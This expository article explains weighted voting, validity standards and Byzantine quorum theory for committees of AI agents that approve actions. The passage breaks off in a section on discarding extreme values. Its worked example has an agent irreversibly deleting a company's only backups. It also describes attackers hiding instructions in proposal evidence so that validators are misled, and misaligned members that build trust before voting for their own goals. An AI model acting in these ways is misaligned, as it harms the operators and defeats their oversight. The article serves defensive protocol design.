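# Weighted voting and policy-constrained agreement among AI agents

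## How AI agents reach a decision by protocol

An AI agent is a program that receives messages, makes decisions and acts on them. In most current systems, the decisions are made by a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots. When several agents must agree on an answer or an action, they need a protocol, a fixed set of rules for who takes part, which messages they exchange and when the matter is settled. In weighted voting, some votes count for more than others. Policy-constrained agreement limits what the group may decide, regardless of the votes. Computer scientists have studied agreement among unreliable machines since about 1980. That work mostly assumed that a machine following the protocol would not misjudge the question, but an agent that uses a language model can follow every rule and still do so.

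### Why ask several agents

One reason for agents to decide together is to pool their answers. A language model draws its output partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers on different runs, and the most frequent answer is often more likely to be correct than a single one. Agents can also read one another's reasoning and revise their answers. In *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents*, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured accuracy before and after such an exchange on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems. The small model Llama 3.1-8B rose from 3% to 54.4%, and the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 rose from 70% to 72%. The small model appears to have adopted the answers of better ones, which is useful but only weak evidence that a group outperforms its best member.

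Another reason is to have agents check one another. He and Yu (2026), in *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure*, argue that a single checker is not enough because different checkers miss different things. For example, one may apply the written rules correctly but use outdated information about the system, while another may have current information but not account for what the business could lose. He and Yu have a stake in the argument because they design a control system for agents called OpenKedge, but this limited point seems right.

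Agents may also belong to different owners. If a buyer's agent and a supplier's agent must settle a delivery date, neither owner will want the other's agent to decide alone.

### One decision from start to finish

Suppose an agent that looks after a company's database receives an alert that the backup volume is 95% full. It finds a folder named `/backups/active/`, misreads "active", and decides that it can safely delete the contents. The folder holds the only copies from which the company could restore its database. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) uses this case to show what can go wrong when an agent has direct access. The agent runs the command and deletes the backups. Suppose instead that five other agents stand between the agent's decision and the database.

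These five are the members, the agents entitled to take part in the group's decision. Kang and Diponegoro (2026), in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, list what a protocol needs to establish membership: rules for admitting, inviting and removing participants, and for giving them roles. This stage also includes capability negotiation, in which agents state, check and agree on what each can do and is permitted to do. For instance, a member with no access to the backup settings should generally not judge a change to them. All five members here are validators, which means they judge someone else's proposal and make none of their own.

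Each member also has a vote weight, by which the protocol multiplies its vote. Suppose the database specialist has weight 3, the members for security, compliance and system dependencies have 2 each, and the member that monitors costs has 1, for a total of 10. In He and Yu's design, the weight represents a validator's past reliability and its expertise in the field. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) describes other systems that start from the confidence each agent reports.

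The database agent then submits its proposal, a candidate answer or action for the group to consider. A proposed action must be specified exactly. In He and Yu's format, a proposal lists the resources it would change, the operations it would perform and the conditions that must still hold afterwards. It comes with a signed record of what the agent observed and which tools it ran.

Before anyone votes, software checks the proposal against a policy, which is a set of machine-checkable rules on what may be proposed, who may approve it and when a human must decide. For example, a policy might forbid database changes outside maintenance hours, and a proposal that broke this rule would not go to a vote. The proposed deletion passes because the command is well formed, the agent has permission to delete files, and no rule covers what "active" means. A rule protecting that folder would have stopped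 it, but only if someone had thought to write one. Policy also sets the terms of the vote. In the prototype that He and Yu describe in *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure*, a low-risk change needs three approvals from at least two classes of checker, and a high-risk change needs four from at least three classes.

Each member then receives the same proposal and evidence, and votes to approve, reject or abstain. A digital signature ties each vote to that proposal, so nobody can reuse it for another. Some designs let members challenge one another's claims before voting. Kang and Diponegoro sketch a design that keeps votes sealed until every member has voted, so late voters can't follow early ones.

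The protocol then counts the votes. A quorum is the number of votes, or the total weight, needed for a decision to count. Suppose approval takes a weight of 7 and rejection takes 4. Both cannot happen at once, since 7 and 4 add up to more than the total weight of 10. If the vote reaches neither figure, the protocol escalates, meaning it hands the decision to a human. He and Yu use a similar rule that counts votes instead of weight. Here are three ways the same panel might vote on the deletion.

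| Member (weight) | Vote A | Vote B | Vote C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database (3) | approve | reject | approve |
| Security (2) | approve | approve | abstain |
| Compliance (2) | approve | approve | approve |
| Dependencies (2) | abstain | reject | reject |
| Cost (1) | approve | approve | approve |
| Weight for / against | 8 / 0 | 5 / 5 | 6 / 2 |
| Result | the deletion runs | the deletion stops | a human decides |

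In vote B three of the five members approve, so a simple majority would have deleted the backups. The weights prevent that, but only because the member with the heaviest vote happens to judge correctly. He and Yu's rule also allows vetoes. If the dependencies member had a veto, vote C would become a rejection.

After an approval, the system should hand over as little power as possible. The prototype issues a temporary permission for the one approved action, and for destructive actions that permission lasts a median of 300 seconds. After a rejection, only the record changes. Escalation has a drawback, which He and Yu point out: people who review dozens of harmless requests an hour start to approve carelessly. It helps if the human sees the objections along with the totals, and Kang and Diponegoro want protocols to preserve minority positions in the decision record for a similar reason.

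### Agreeing on the same thing and agreeing on the right thing

Vote A is a valid agreement, even though the company lost its backups as a result. The members are entitled to vote, their signatures are genuine, and their combined weight is well over the quorum.

In their classic 1982 paper, *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, Lamport, Shostak and Pease described generals camped around a city who must agree on a plan by messenger while some of them are traitors. All loyal generals must adopt the same plan, and a few traitors must not be able to make them adopt a bad one. They called the second condition hard to formalize, because it requires defining a bad plan, and did not attempt it. They settled for a majority vote, reasoning that a few traitors can change the result only when the loyal generals are almost evenly split, in which case neither option could be called bad. That works when the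 generals' opinions are the only standard available. It does not work for a question such as whether a folder of backups is the last copy, because the answer does not depend on anyone's opinion.

Safety means that the group never adopts a forbidden result, such as two conflicting decisions. Liveness means that the group eventually reaches a decision, and validity means that its decisions meet a stated standard. *On the Validity of Consensus* (Civit, Gilbert and colleagues, 2023) shows that safety and liveness are not enough, because a group that always gives one preset answer never contradicts itself and always finishes, though it is useless.

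The result therefore depends on which standard of validity the protocol uses, and there are many. Under strong validity, if all correctly working members propose the same value, the group may decide only that value. "Correctly working" means following the protocol, so if all five members misread the folder name and proposed to delete it, this standard would require the deletion. Under external validity, the decision must pass a fixed test, such as "at least one restore point remains". This is much closer to what the company wants, but somebody has to be able to write and run the test. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) considers cases where the test is too expensive, too dependent on context or too vague to run, so a committee's votes stand in for it. The vote is then the only check on whether the decision is right, and a wrong vote goes through with every formal requirement met.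 The paper adds that even a decision that passes the test can do damage when carried out, if the test leaves out something that matters.

A group can also fail to agree when every member's proposal is acceptable. Suppose the members look for a better way to free disk space. One wants to compress old logs, another wants a larger volume, and a third wants to move old backups to cheaper storage. Any of these would work, but none collects a weight of 7, so the disk fills up. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) saw something similar in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, when they asked groups of agents to settle on one number. Many groups ran out of time, even though any member's starting number was acceptable.

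The result can also depend on when the protocol stops. Ruan and colleagues describe three agents that answer a mathematics problem with 17, 17 and 13, where 13 is correct. After the agents exchange their reasoning, one of them finds its mistake and the answers become 13, 17 and 13. A protocol therefore returns the right answer only if it waits a round instead of stopping at the first majority.

A larger quorum increases safety but reduces liveness. With a quorum of 5 out of 10, the database and security members could approve one plan while the other three approved its opposite. With a quorum of 10, a single silent member blocks every decision.

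### Four kinds of bad member

A crashed member stops responding. Ruan and colleagues also count an agent whose reasoning never ends as crashed, which makes sense because the other members get no response in either case. A crashed member cannot approve anything harmful, but it does withhold its weight. If the database member stops responding, the remaining four have a combined weight of exactly 7, so all four must approve before anything passes.

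A mistaken member follows the protocol, replying on time with a valid signature, but gives the wrong answer. If only the cost member misreads "active", its vote has a weight of 1 and the others can outvote it. Correlated errors, which several members make on the same cases more often than chance would produce, are more dangerous. Members built on the same language model, or reading the same misleading document, are likely to make them. If the database, security and compliance members all misread the word, their combined weight of 7 is enough for the deletion to run. He and Yu distinguish errors that concentrate on one wrong result, which can get it approved, from errors that scatter across different results, which mostly prevent any decision. Whether a wrong result passes therefore depends on how much weight supports it, not just on how many members are wrong.

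A compromised member is one whose behaviour an outsider has taken over or altered. With language models, this may not require a break-in. In *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, He and Yu describe an attacker who hides instructions in the proposal or its evidence, which validators have to read to judge the proposal. The same text can reach all five members. Theorists usually plan for the worst and treat a compromised member as Byzantine, meaning that it may behave in any way, including lying and sending different messages to different members. Suppose each member counts the votes for itself, and approvals stand at 5. A Byzantine dependencies member tells some members that it approves and others that it rejects. The first group counts 7 and considers the deletion approved, while the second still counts 5. Signed messages make such conflicting votes much easier to expose. Lamport and colleagues proved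 that without signatures, no protocol can guarantee agreement unless more than two-thirds of the members follow the protocol.

A misaligned member pursues goals other than those its operators intended, without any outside attack. It can do anything to a vote that a compromised member can. It is probably harder to catch, because there is no intrusion to find and the member can vote sensibly for months until a proposal affects its goal. If its weight depends on its track record, that weight will be high by then. *The Honest Quorum Problem* does not list misaligned members as a separate fault type. The cautious choice is to class them as Byzantine, but the designer then has to guess how many there are, and several members built from one model may well share the same unwanted goal.

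### What kinds of evidence there are

Most of the work on language-model agents dates from 2025 and 2026, and much of it is preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. There are several kinds of evidence, and they support quite different claims.

A protocol can be proven to guarantee agreement under stated assumptions, but language-model agents may still fail to reach it. When B of N agents misbehave and all agents can message one another, an algorithm that guarantees agreement exists exactly when N is at least 3B + 1. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) reports that groups of prompted agents failed to agree even when N was well above that minimum.

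Kang and Diponegoro read the published specifications of five agent protocols and found no standard means of voting in any of them. Developers can still build voting on top of these protocols.

In experiments with AI agents, researchers control the conditions and set the task, so they know exactly what counts as success. Berdoz and colleagues ran 600 simulations with no saboteurs, and in 41.6% of them every agent ended with the same acceptable number. They used two small models from a single family and a task that gave no agent a stake in the result, so the percentage is not a reliable estimate for other systems.

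Tests of approval committees come closer to the database case. He and Yu tested a weighted committee they had designed themselves on 500 scenarios and report that it approved 0.3% of unsafe changes, against 18.5% for a single validator. They left ambiguous scenarios out of the safety figures, though those are presumably the cases where a committee is most needed. He and Yu caution that a 100% score on the synthetic workload in *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* shows that the software enforced the limits they had built in and doesn't establish whether those limits were right.

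Records from systems in use include real consequences and attackers that researchers didn't script, which all of these lack. But operators rarely run the same decisions through a second system for comparison, and when a committee blocks an action, often nobody finds out whether the action would have done harm.

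## Theory of weighted votes

In the database example, the specialist's vote counted three times as much as the cost member's. Whether that ratio makes sense depends on how often each is right, and there is an exact formula for the ratio on yes-or-no questions.

Let x be +1 if a member approves, −1 if it rejects and 0 if it abstains, and let w be its vote weight. A group of n members approves when

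w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ > t

The threshold t is 0 for a weighted majority, and higher if approval needs a larger margin. With more than two options, the group usually adopts the option backed by the most weight.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The oldest result concerns equal weights. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet considered a group that chooses between a correct and an incorrect option by simple majority. He assumed that each member has the same probability p, above 1/2, of being right, and that the members are independent, so knowing whether one is right gives no information about the others. Under these assumptions, a larger group is more likely to be right than a smaller one (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties), and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows.

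*Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) shows that if each member is right 60% of the time, a group of three is right 64.8% of the time and a group of seven 71.0%. If each member is right 80% of the time, the figures are 89.6% and 96.7%. If each member is right less than half the time, adding members makes the group less accurate.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to independent tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. With more tosses, the share of correct ones gets closer to p, the probability that each vote is correct. If p is above a half, the majority is therefore almost certainly correct when there are many votes.

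Correlated errors violate the independence assumption, even when members vote in secret. The assumption about p can also fail, because p depends on which cases are counted. An agent could be right about 90% of storage changes and still be wrong about most folders with misleading names. On those folders, adding more agents of the same kind would make the group more likely to choose the wrong answer.

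### Why the best weight is a logarithm

Condorcet's members are all equally good. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, dealt with members who share a goal but differ in ability, and Shapley and Grofman reached the same result separately. If the members are independent and both options are equally likely to be correct beforehand, the rule most likely to give the right answer is a weighted majority with

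w = log(p / (1 − p))

The fraction p/(1 − p) is the odds that the member is right. With natural logarithms, the weight is 0 for a member that is right half the time, 0.41 at 60%, 2.20 at 90% and 4.60 at 99%. A member that is right 40% of the time has weight −0.41, so the group treats its approval as a mild reason to reject. Another base would multiply every weight by the same number and change no result.

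*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) includes a short derivation for language models. An agent that is right 90% of the time approves with probability 0.9 if approval is correct and 0.1 if it is not, so its approval is nine times as likely in the first case. For an agent that is right 60% of the time, the ratio is 1.5. Because the agents are independent, the ratios multiply, and approvals from three 60% agents favour approval by 1.5³, or about 3.4 to 1. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into a sum of weighted votes, and the total is the logarithm of the odds that approval is correct, given all the votes. No rule using the same votes can be right more often than one that always picks the more probable option.

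A member's best weight depends only on its own accuracy. Shapley and Grofman call this counterintuitive. It is convenient for groups of agents because the other weights stay the same when a member joins or leaves.

If approval is less likely to be correct from the start, or a wrong approval does more harm than a wrong rejection, the weights stay the same and the threshold t rises. Suppose that wrongly deleting the backups would be 100 times as bad as wrongly keeping them. The group should then delete only if the odds of being right are better than 100 to 1, so t is log 100, or 4.61. One 90% agent and four 60% agents have a combined weight of 3.82. Even if all five approve, the odds are only about 46 to 1, so they should never delete the backups on their votes alone.

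Accuracy can also be the wrong measure. Suppose 95% of proposals are harmless, and a validator approves 99% of harmless and harmful proposals alike. It is right about 94% of the time, so the formula would give it a weight of 2.77, although its vote carries no information. The formula fails because it assumes that the two options are equally likely and that a member is equally accurate on both. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) gives a more general version, which takes the log-odds that a member approves a harmless proposal and subtracts the log-odds that it approves a harmful one. This gives the validator a weight of zero.

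### One strong agent and four weak ones

If a group has one agent that is right 90% of the time and four that are right 60% of the time, all independent, the best weights are 2.20 for the strong agent and 0.41 for each weak one. The four weak agents have a combined weight of 1.62, so the strong agent outweighs them even when they all disagree with it. Siding with the strong agent is correct in that case, because the evidence favours it by 9 to 5.06, which gives it a 64% chance of being right.

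The weighted group is therefore right 90% of the time, as often as the strong agent alone. With equal votes, the group is right if the strong agent and at least two of the others are right, or if the strong agent is wrong and at least three of the others are right. The probabilities of these two cases add up to 78.6%.

The four weak agents contribute nothing here, but that depends on how many agents there are and how accurate each one is. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Beyond Majority Voting* that the weighted group is more accurate than its best member unless that member weighs at least as much as all the others together. In this group, the strong agent reaches that weight at an accuracy of 83.5%. A second strong agent would also make the weak ones useful. Shapley and Grofman work through a group with accuracies of 90%, 90%, 60%, 60% and 60%, in which the best weights let the three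 weak members decide whenever the two strong ones disagree. That group is right 92.7% of the time, compared with 87.7% for equal votes.

Suppose an attacker takes over the strong agent and makes it always vote for the wrong option. The weighted group is then never right, while a group with equal votes is still right 47.5% of the time. The table also includes a compromise in which the strong agent has weight 3 and the other four have weight 1 each, so the four can outvote it only if they all agree.

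| Weights (strong agent, each weak agent) | No agent compromised | Strong agent always wrong | One weak agent always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.20 and 0.41 | 90.0% | 0% | 90.0% |
| 3 and 1 | 89.0% | 13.0% | 84.2% |
| 1 and 1 | 78.6% | 47.5% | 60.5% |

Weights chosen for accuracy concentrate risk in the members with the best records. The formula uses past accuracy and ignores the chance that a member changes, so it gives the most weight to the member an attacker would most like to control. The same weights protect the group against attacks on the four weak agents, since an attacker who controlled all of them could not change any result. Weighting therefore makes sense if the operators can secure the strong agent much better than the rest.

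If only the strong agent is at risk, equal votes are more accurate once its chance of being compromised exceeds about 19%. This calculation probably makes weighting look better than it is, because it assumes attacks happen at random, while a real attacker can save the compromised agent for the most important decision. Equal votes are also a weak defence, since they are right only 47.5% of the time when the strong agent is compromised, which is slightly worse than tossing a coin.

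### Weight and power

In the weighted group, the strong agent has 58% of the total weight and decides every vote, so the weak agents, with 11% each, never affect the result. A member's weight is a poor guide to its power, meaning its ability to change what the group decides.

The Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, measures a member's power as the fraction of cases in which that member's vote determines the result. Each case is one combination of yes and no votes by the other members, so a group of n has 2ⁿ⁻¹ cases, and a group of five has 16. The strong agent's vote determines the result in all 16 cases, so its index is 1, and each weak agent's is 0. With equal votes, a member determines the result when the other four split two against two, which happens in 6 of the 16 cases, so everyone has an index of 0.375. Some writers instead divide each member's count by the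 total of all members' counts, so that the shares add up to 1.

The database panel from the first section had weights of 3, 2, 2, 2 and 1, and approval needed 7. The database specialist's index is 7/16, the three members with weight 2 have 5/16 each, and the cost member has 1/16. The cost member has a third of the specialist's weight but a seventh of the specialist's power, because its approval changes the outcome only when the three members with weight 2 approve and the specialist does not.

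Very different weights can also give the same power. For their group with two strong members, Shapley and Grofman list several sets of weights that all produce the same winner in every vote. One set gives the strong members 0.47 each and the weak ones 0.02 each, and another gives them 0.26 and 0.16. Under both sets, a strong member's index is 8/16 and a weak member's is 4/16, so a member with 2% of the weight can have half the power of one with 47%.

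Anyone who limits a member's weight as a safety measure should therefore check whether the limit also reduces the member's power. In the group with a single strong agent, cutting that agent's weight from 2.20 to 1.70 would not change any result, but cutting it to 1.60 would let the other four outvote it together. The index treats all combinations of votes as equally likely. Real members agree more often than this assumption implies, so the index describes the voting rule and does not predict how often a member will be decisive.

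### Strategic voting

So far, every member has voted for what it believes to be right. A member votes strategically when it votes against its own judgement or preference to get a result it likes better.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s, applies to voting rules that pick a single winner from three or more options without using chance. If members may rank the options in any order and any option can win, then either one member always gets its first choice, or a member can sometimes get a result it prefers by submitting a false ranking.

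The search for disk space illustrates this. The option with the most weight wins. The security and compliance members, with a combined weight of 4, want to move old backups. The database specialist, with a weight of 3, wants a larger volume. The dependencies and cost members, also with a combined weight of 3, want to compress logs. If each member votes for its first choice, moving the backups wins, although this is the dependencies member's last choice. If that member votes instead for its second choice, the larger volume, that option wins with a weight of 5.

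The theorem guarantees only that such a situation exists. It may be rare, and a member has to know or guess a good deal about the other votes to exploit it. The theorem does not cover yes-or-no questions. In a weighted vote between two options, a member that wants approval can never help its cause by voting to reject. The theorem also does not cover rules that use chance, such as drawing one member at random and adopting its first choice. The remaining exception, in which one member always gets its way, is what the best weights produced for the group with one strong agent, so it is not an attractive way to avoid the problem.

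David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks showed in 1996 that members with a shared goal can have a different reason to vote against their own judgement. Suppose three members are each right 60% of the time, the proposal is as likely to be good as bad, and approval must be unanimous. A member that thinks the proposal is bad can change the result only if the other two approve. In that case, their two equally reliable opinions outweigh its own, so it should approve too. If all three reason this way, their approvals give very little information about the proposal. The log-odds rule avoids this problem if the accuracies are correct and the others vote honestly, because honest votes then give the most accurate decision.

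A language-model agent that only has to judge a proposal may not prefer any particular outcome. Strategic voting becomes a concern when the agents belong to different owners, like the buyer and supplier who had to settle a delivery date, or when a misaligned member wants a particular result. Sealed votes help somewhat because each member has to guess how the others will vote.

Designers can also try to reward honesty. In peer prediction, a member earns a higher score when its answer helps predict what other members report. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies such scores to the full written reasoning of language models and presents theorems that support using them as a training reward for trustworthy answers. According to the paper, majority voting works only if most members are truthful.

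### Rules that use more than the votes

The log-odds formula needs each member's accuracy, and measuring it takes many questions with known answers. Such answers are often missing for approvals of real actions. Several recent rules instead estimate accuracy from how often the members agree.

Ai and colleagues start with the case in which the accuracies are known. For a question with K options, their Optimal Weight rule sets

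w = log((K − 1)p / (1 − p))

With two options, this is the log-odds formula. Provably, no other rule using the same information is more accurate on average, provided that the members are independent once the correct answer is fixed. With four options, the 90% agent has weight 3.30 and each 60% agent has 1.50, so three weak agents that agree now outweigh the strong one. Wrong answers tend to scatter when there are more ways to be wrong, which makes agreement stronger evidence. An agent that dominates yes-or-no approvals may therefore have much less influence when the same group chooses among several plans.

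The second rule, Inverse Surprising Popularity, does not need known answers. It uses a table of how often each member gives each answer, given another member's answer, which anyone can compile by asking the group many questions. For each candidate answer, the rule counts the votes and subtracts the number the table would predict if the other members had answered differently. The answer with the largest surplus wins.

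For example, suppose two members are always right and two toss coins on a yes-or-no question. A quarter of the time, both coin-tossers are wrong and the vote is tied at two each. If ties are broken at random, majority voting is right 7/8 of the time overall. The new rule is always right, because the table shows that the first two members always agree, while each coin-tosser agrees with any other member only half the time.

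Ai and colleagues prove that, if agents are independent and do no worse than chance, the correct answer's average surplus is at least as large under this rule as under majority voting. This does not guarantee higher accuracy, since a rule can have a larger average surplus without picking the correct answer more often. In a simulation with four agents whose accuracies ranged from 60% to 90%, the rule answered 90.5% of yes-or-no questions correctly, compared with 85.1% for majority voting and 90.3% for the best single agent.

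The gains on real questions were smaller. The researchers combined four models, including GPT-4o and Phi-4, and also tried the Optimal Weight rule with accuracies estimated from the agreement table. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, that version scored 90.4% and majority voting 89.3%, but the best single model scored 91.0%. Ai and colleagues call the comparison with the best model unfair, because nobody can identify that model without known answers. That's reasonable for unlabelled data, but an operator who can get a few hundred labelled questions should probably test whether the best single model beats the vote.

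Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, estimate each model's reliability iteratively. They start with a guess and use it to calculate how likely each answer is to be correct. They then update each model's reliability according to how likely its answers were to be correct, and repeat both steps until the estimates stop changing. When each model gives a single answer, the final vote is exactly the log-odds vote. Nine small models combined in this way got 76.9% of 1,560 questions right, 2.0 points more than the best single model and about the same as with weights fitted to known answers. Much of the improvement over majority voting came from counting how each model spread its support across the answers, instead of only its first choice. This added 8.4 points, and weighting the models added another 5.5.

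Rozza and colleagues also prove, again assuming independence, that agreement patterns are enough to determine the reliabilities if there are at least three options and at least three models that differ from random guessing. Approval votes have only two options, so the result does not cover them. On a yes-or-no question, members that are right 90% of the time agree as often as members that are wrong 90% of the time, so someone has to know from another source that the members are better than chance.

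These methods can also fail when some members are copies of one model. In the example with two perfect members and two coin-tossers, the agreement table would look the same if the two perfect members were replaced by copies of one model that guessed at random. Inverse Surprising Popularity would then follow the copies and be right half the time.

Balasubramanian and colleagues address this by including the correlations in the rule. Their model has a term for each pair of judges that measures how strongly their votes are correlated. If these terms are the same whether the correct answer is yes or no, the best rule is still a weighted vote, with adjusted weights. If they differ, the best rule also depends on which judges vote together, and no set of weights can reproduce it. The paper proves that in some such cases, even though every judge is better than chance, the error rate of a vote weighted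 as if the judges were independent does not fall to zero however many judges are added. This happens because the judges sometimes all choose the wrong answer, and a rule that assumes independence counts their agreement as overwhelming evidence.

Shapley and Grofman described a simpler case of this kind in 1984. An opponent can deceive exactly one of three voters, and nobody knows which one. A unanimous answer must be wrong, because the deceived voter also gave it. The group does best to follow a two-to-one majority and do the opposite of a unanimous one. If each of the other two voters is right 90% of the time, reversing unanimous votes raises the group's accuracy from 81% to 82%. No weighted vote with positive weights can follow this rule, because an extra approval can never turn an approval into a rejection.

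Estimating the correlations between judges requires far more data than estimating their accuracies. Nine judges form 36 pairs, and if the correlations depend on the correct answer, each pair needs one estimate for harmless proposals and another for harmful ones. There may be too few harmful proposals to estimate the latter.

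## Theory of quorums with faulty or mistaken members

Good vote weights make a group more accurate on average. But an operator who wants to protect backups from a compromised member needs a guarantee that holds whatever that member does. Computer scientists get this guarantee by assuming a limit on the number of bad members, then working out how large the group and its quorum must be. They call a member honest if it follows the protocol, even if its judgement is wrong.

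### Byzantine agreement

In *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980) began with the problem of keeping a computer working when some of its processors fail. Several processors might read the same sensor and get slightly different values. If they exchange readings and take the average, they normally agree. But a faulty processor can report different values to different processors, so that they calculate different averages.

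The paper set two requirements. After exchanging messages, all honest processors must hold the same list, with one entry for each processor, and each honest processor's entry must be its actual value. A faulty processor's entry can be anything, as long as all honest processors record the same thing. The honest processors can then apply any rule to the list, such as an average or a weighted vote, and all get the same result.

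Three members cannot do this if one of them may be Byzantine. Suppose A, B and C vote on the deletion, and C tells A that it approves and B that it rejects. B then tells A that C rejected, and A cannot tell whether C lied or B is misreporting. If B is misreporting, C is honest and A must record "approve", so A has to record "approve" in both cases. By the same reasoning, B has to record "reject", so when C is the liar, the two honest members disagree. More rounds of messages do not help, because a lying B could send A the same messages as an honest B that C had deceived. The argument extends to larger groups by dividing them into three blocs that each behave like one member, which is why more than two-thirds of the members must follow the protocol.

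A fourth member solves the problem. In the first round, each member states its vote, and in the second, each reports what it heard from the others. Every honest member then has three reports of D's vote, one from D and two from other members. It records the majority, or a blank if all three differ. If D told A and B that it approves and told C that it rejects, each of them has two approvals and one rejection and records "approve". If D gave three different answers, they all record a blank. Tolerating f faulty members takes f + 1 rounds and at least 3f + 1 members.

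Lamport and colleagues named the problem two years later in "The Byzantine Generals Problem". Lamport later wrote that introducing the name was the main reason for writing the paper. The paper also included a simpler algorithm and results for networks in which some members cannot message each other directly.

Digital signatures change the result. If nobody can alter a signed message without detection, A and B can exchange the votes they received and see that C signed both. Pease and colleagues proved that with signatures, the honest members can agree on the list however many members are faulty. Lamport's later note on their paper gives 2f + 1 as the number of members needed with signatures. The two results probably differ because the group next takes a majority vote over the list, which is only useful if honest members outnumber faulty ones.

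### Why quorums must overlap

The 1980 paper assumed that messages arrive almost at once, so a member can tell when another has failed to send one. On most real networks, a member cannot distinguish a late message from one that was never sent. Protocols for such networks need 3f + 1 members to tolerate f Byzantine ones, even when members sign their messages.

Let N be the number of members, f the maximum number of Byzantine members, and q the quorum size. Byzantine members may never send their votes, so q can be at most N − f. The quorum must also be large enough to stop the group from approving two conflicting proposals. Any two quorums share at least 2q − N members. If this overlap is larger than f, it includes at least one honest member. Honest members do not sign conflicting votes, so two conflicting proposals cannot both reach a quorum.

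Putting q = N − f into 2q − N > f gives N > 3f. With exactly 3f + 1 members, the only quorum size that works is 2f + 1, and any two quorums share at least f + 1 members. Pease and colleagues already used the same fact about overlapping sets in their proof.

A group of ten can tolerate three Byzantine members with a quorum of seven, since any two quorums share at least four members, at least one of whom is honest. With a quorum of six, the three Byzantine members could sign two opposite plans. Each plan would need only three more votes, and the seven honest members could provide enough for both.

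### Quorums by weight

David Gifford's *Weighted Voting for Replicated Data* (1979) described the first widely known system of weighted quorums, which kept copies of a file on several computers. Each copy has a number of votes. A program needs r votes to read the file and w votes to change it, and r + w must exceed the total number of votes. Every read therefore reaches at least one copy with the latest change, which the program identifies by its version number. The file's owner can give more votes to a copy on a faster or more reliable computer. The system tolerates computers that are switched off or out of date, but not one that reports a false version number.

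To tolerate lying members, the overlap must weigh more than all the Byzantine members together. Dahlia Malkhi and Michael Reiter worked out overlap conditions of this kind in *Byzantine Quorum Systems* (1998). If W is the total weight, F the largest combined weight that Byzantine members may have, and Q the quorum, the two conditions become

2Q − W > F and Q ≤ W − F

and together they require W > 3F.

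The database panel has weights of 3, 2, 2, 2 and 1, and approval needs 7. Any two approvals overlap by a weight of at least 4, so the panel can tolerate Byzantine members with a combined weight of up to 3. That covers the database specialist alone, or the cost member together with one member of weight 2, but not two members of weight 2. If the specialist's weight rose from 3 to 4, no quorum could tolerate a Byzantine specialist, because preventing conflicting approvals would take a quorum of 8 out of 11 and the other members have only 7.

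In general, a group cannot tolerate a Byzantine member that holds a third or more of the weight. For a group of one strong agent and four weak ones, the weights that maximised accuracy gave the strong agent 58% of the total.

Another weakness is that the panel rejects a proposal at a weight of 4, which overlaps with the approval quorum of 7 by only 1. Suppose the specialist rejects and the three members with weight 2 approve. A Byzantine cost member can tell some members that it approves, which brings approvals to 7, and tell others that it rejects, which brings rejections to 4. Some members would then consider the deletion approved while others considered it rejected. To tolerate a Byzantine weight of 3, the two quorums must add up to more than 13, so rejection would also need 7. More proposals would then reach neither quorum and go to a human. A single service that counts all the votes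 avoids the problem, but the panel then depends entirely on that service.

### Guaranteeing the honest members' choice

Overlapping quorums stop a group from making two decisions, but a Byzantine member can still influence which decision the group makes. In *Exact Fault-Tolerant Consensus with Voting Validity*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2023) studied a stricter standard called voting validity, which requires the result to be the option with the most votes among honest members.

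Their example has ten members, three of them Byzantine. The seven honest members cast three votes for option 0, two for option 1 and one each for options 2 and 3, so option 0 should win. If all three Byzantine members vote for option 1, it wins five votes to three. The honest members cannot correct the count, because they don't know which votes are honest.

Xu and colleagues prove that no protocol can guarantee voting validity unless the most popular option among honest members leads the next one by more than f votes. Let B be the number of honest votes for the second most popular option and C the number for all the remaining options. The same condition is then

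N > 2f + 2B + C

The group also needs N > 3f so that its members agree on a single result. With ten members and f = 3, these requirements are met if the seven honest members split 5–1–1 among three options, but not if they split 5–2 between two. The guarantee therefore holds only when the honest members already mostly agree.

The same lead is necessary even if faulty members can only crash, because a member may vote for the second option and then crash. Its vote still counts, although it no longer belongs to an honest member.

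Nobody can check from the votes alone whether the honest lead was large enough. Xu and colleagues therefore give a more cautious protocol, in which a member supports an option only if it leads by more than f among the votes that member has received. A visible lead of exactly f could come from a tie among honest members plus f Byzantine votes. If this protocol produces a result, it is the honest members' choice, but it may never produce one. Byzantine votes can reduce the visible lead by f, so the group is certain to finish only if the honest lead is more than 2f. With ten members and f = 3, all seven honest members would have to agree. With f = 1, a 6–3 split among the nine honest members is enough.

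The researchers suggest voting again when the protocol doesn't finish, in case some members change their minds. For a group of agents that approves actions, handing the decision to a human would often make more sense when the lead is f or less.

Members can sometimes decide before every vote is in. Suppose seven of ten members have voted, five for one option and one each for two others. Even if the last three votes all go to the same rival, it will have only four. Deciding early helps when the members are language-model agents, which may take a long time to answer or never finish.

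The results assume that honest members do not try to persuade one another, but agents that debate before voting do. A Byzantine agent that persuades one honest member to switch from the leading option to the runner-up reduces the lead by two, and its own vote reduces it by one more. A limit of f votes therefore understates the effect that f Byzantine agents can have in a debate.

### Discarding extreme values

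When the answer is a number, a group can limit the influence of Byzantine members without a formal vote. Suppose several agents estimate how many days remain before a disk fills. Each has its own estimate and receives those of its neighbours, the agents that can message it directly.

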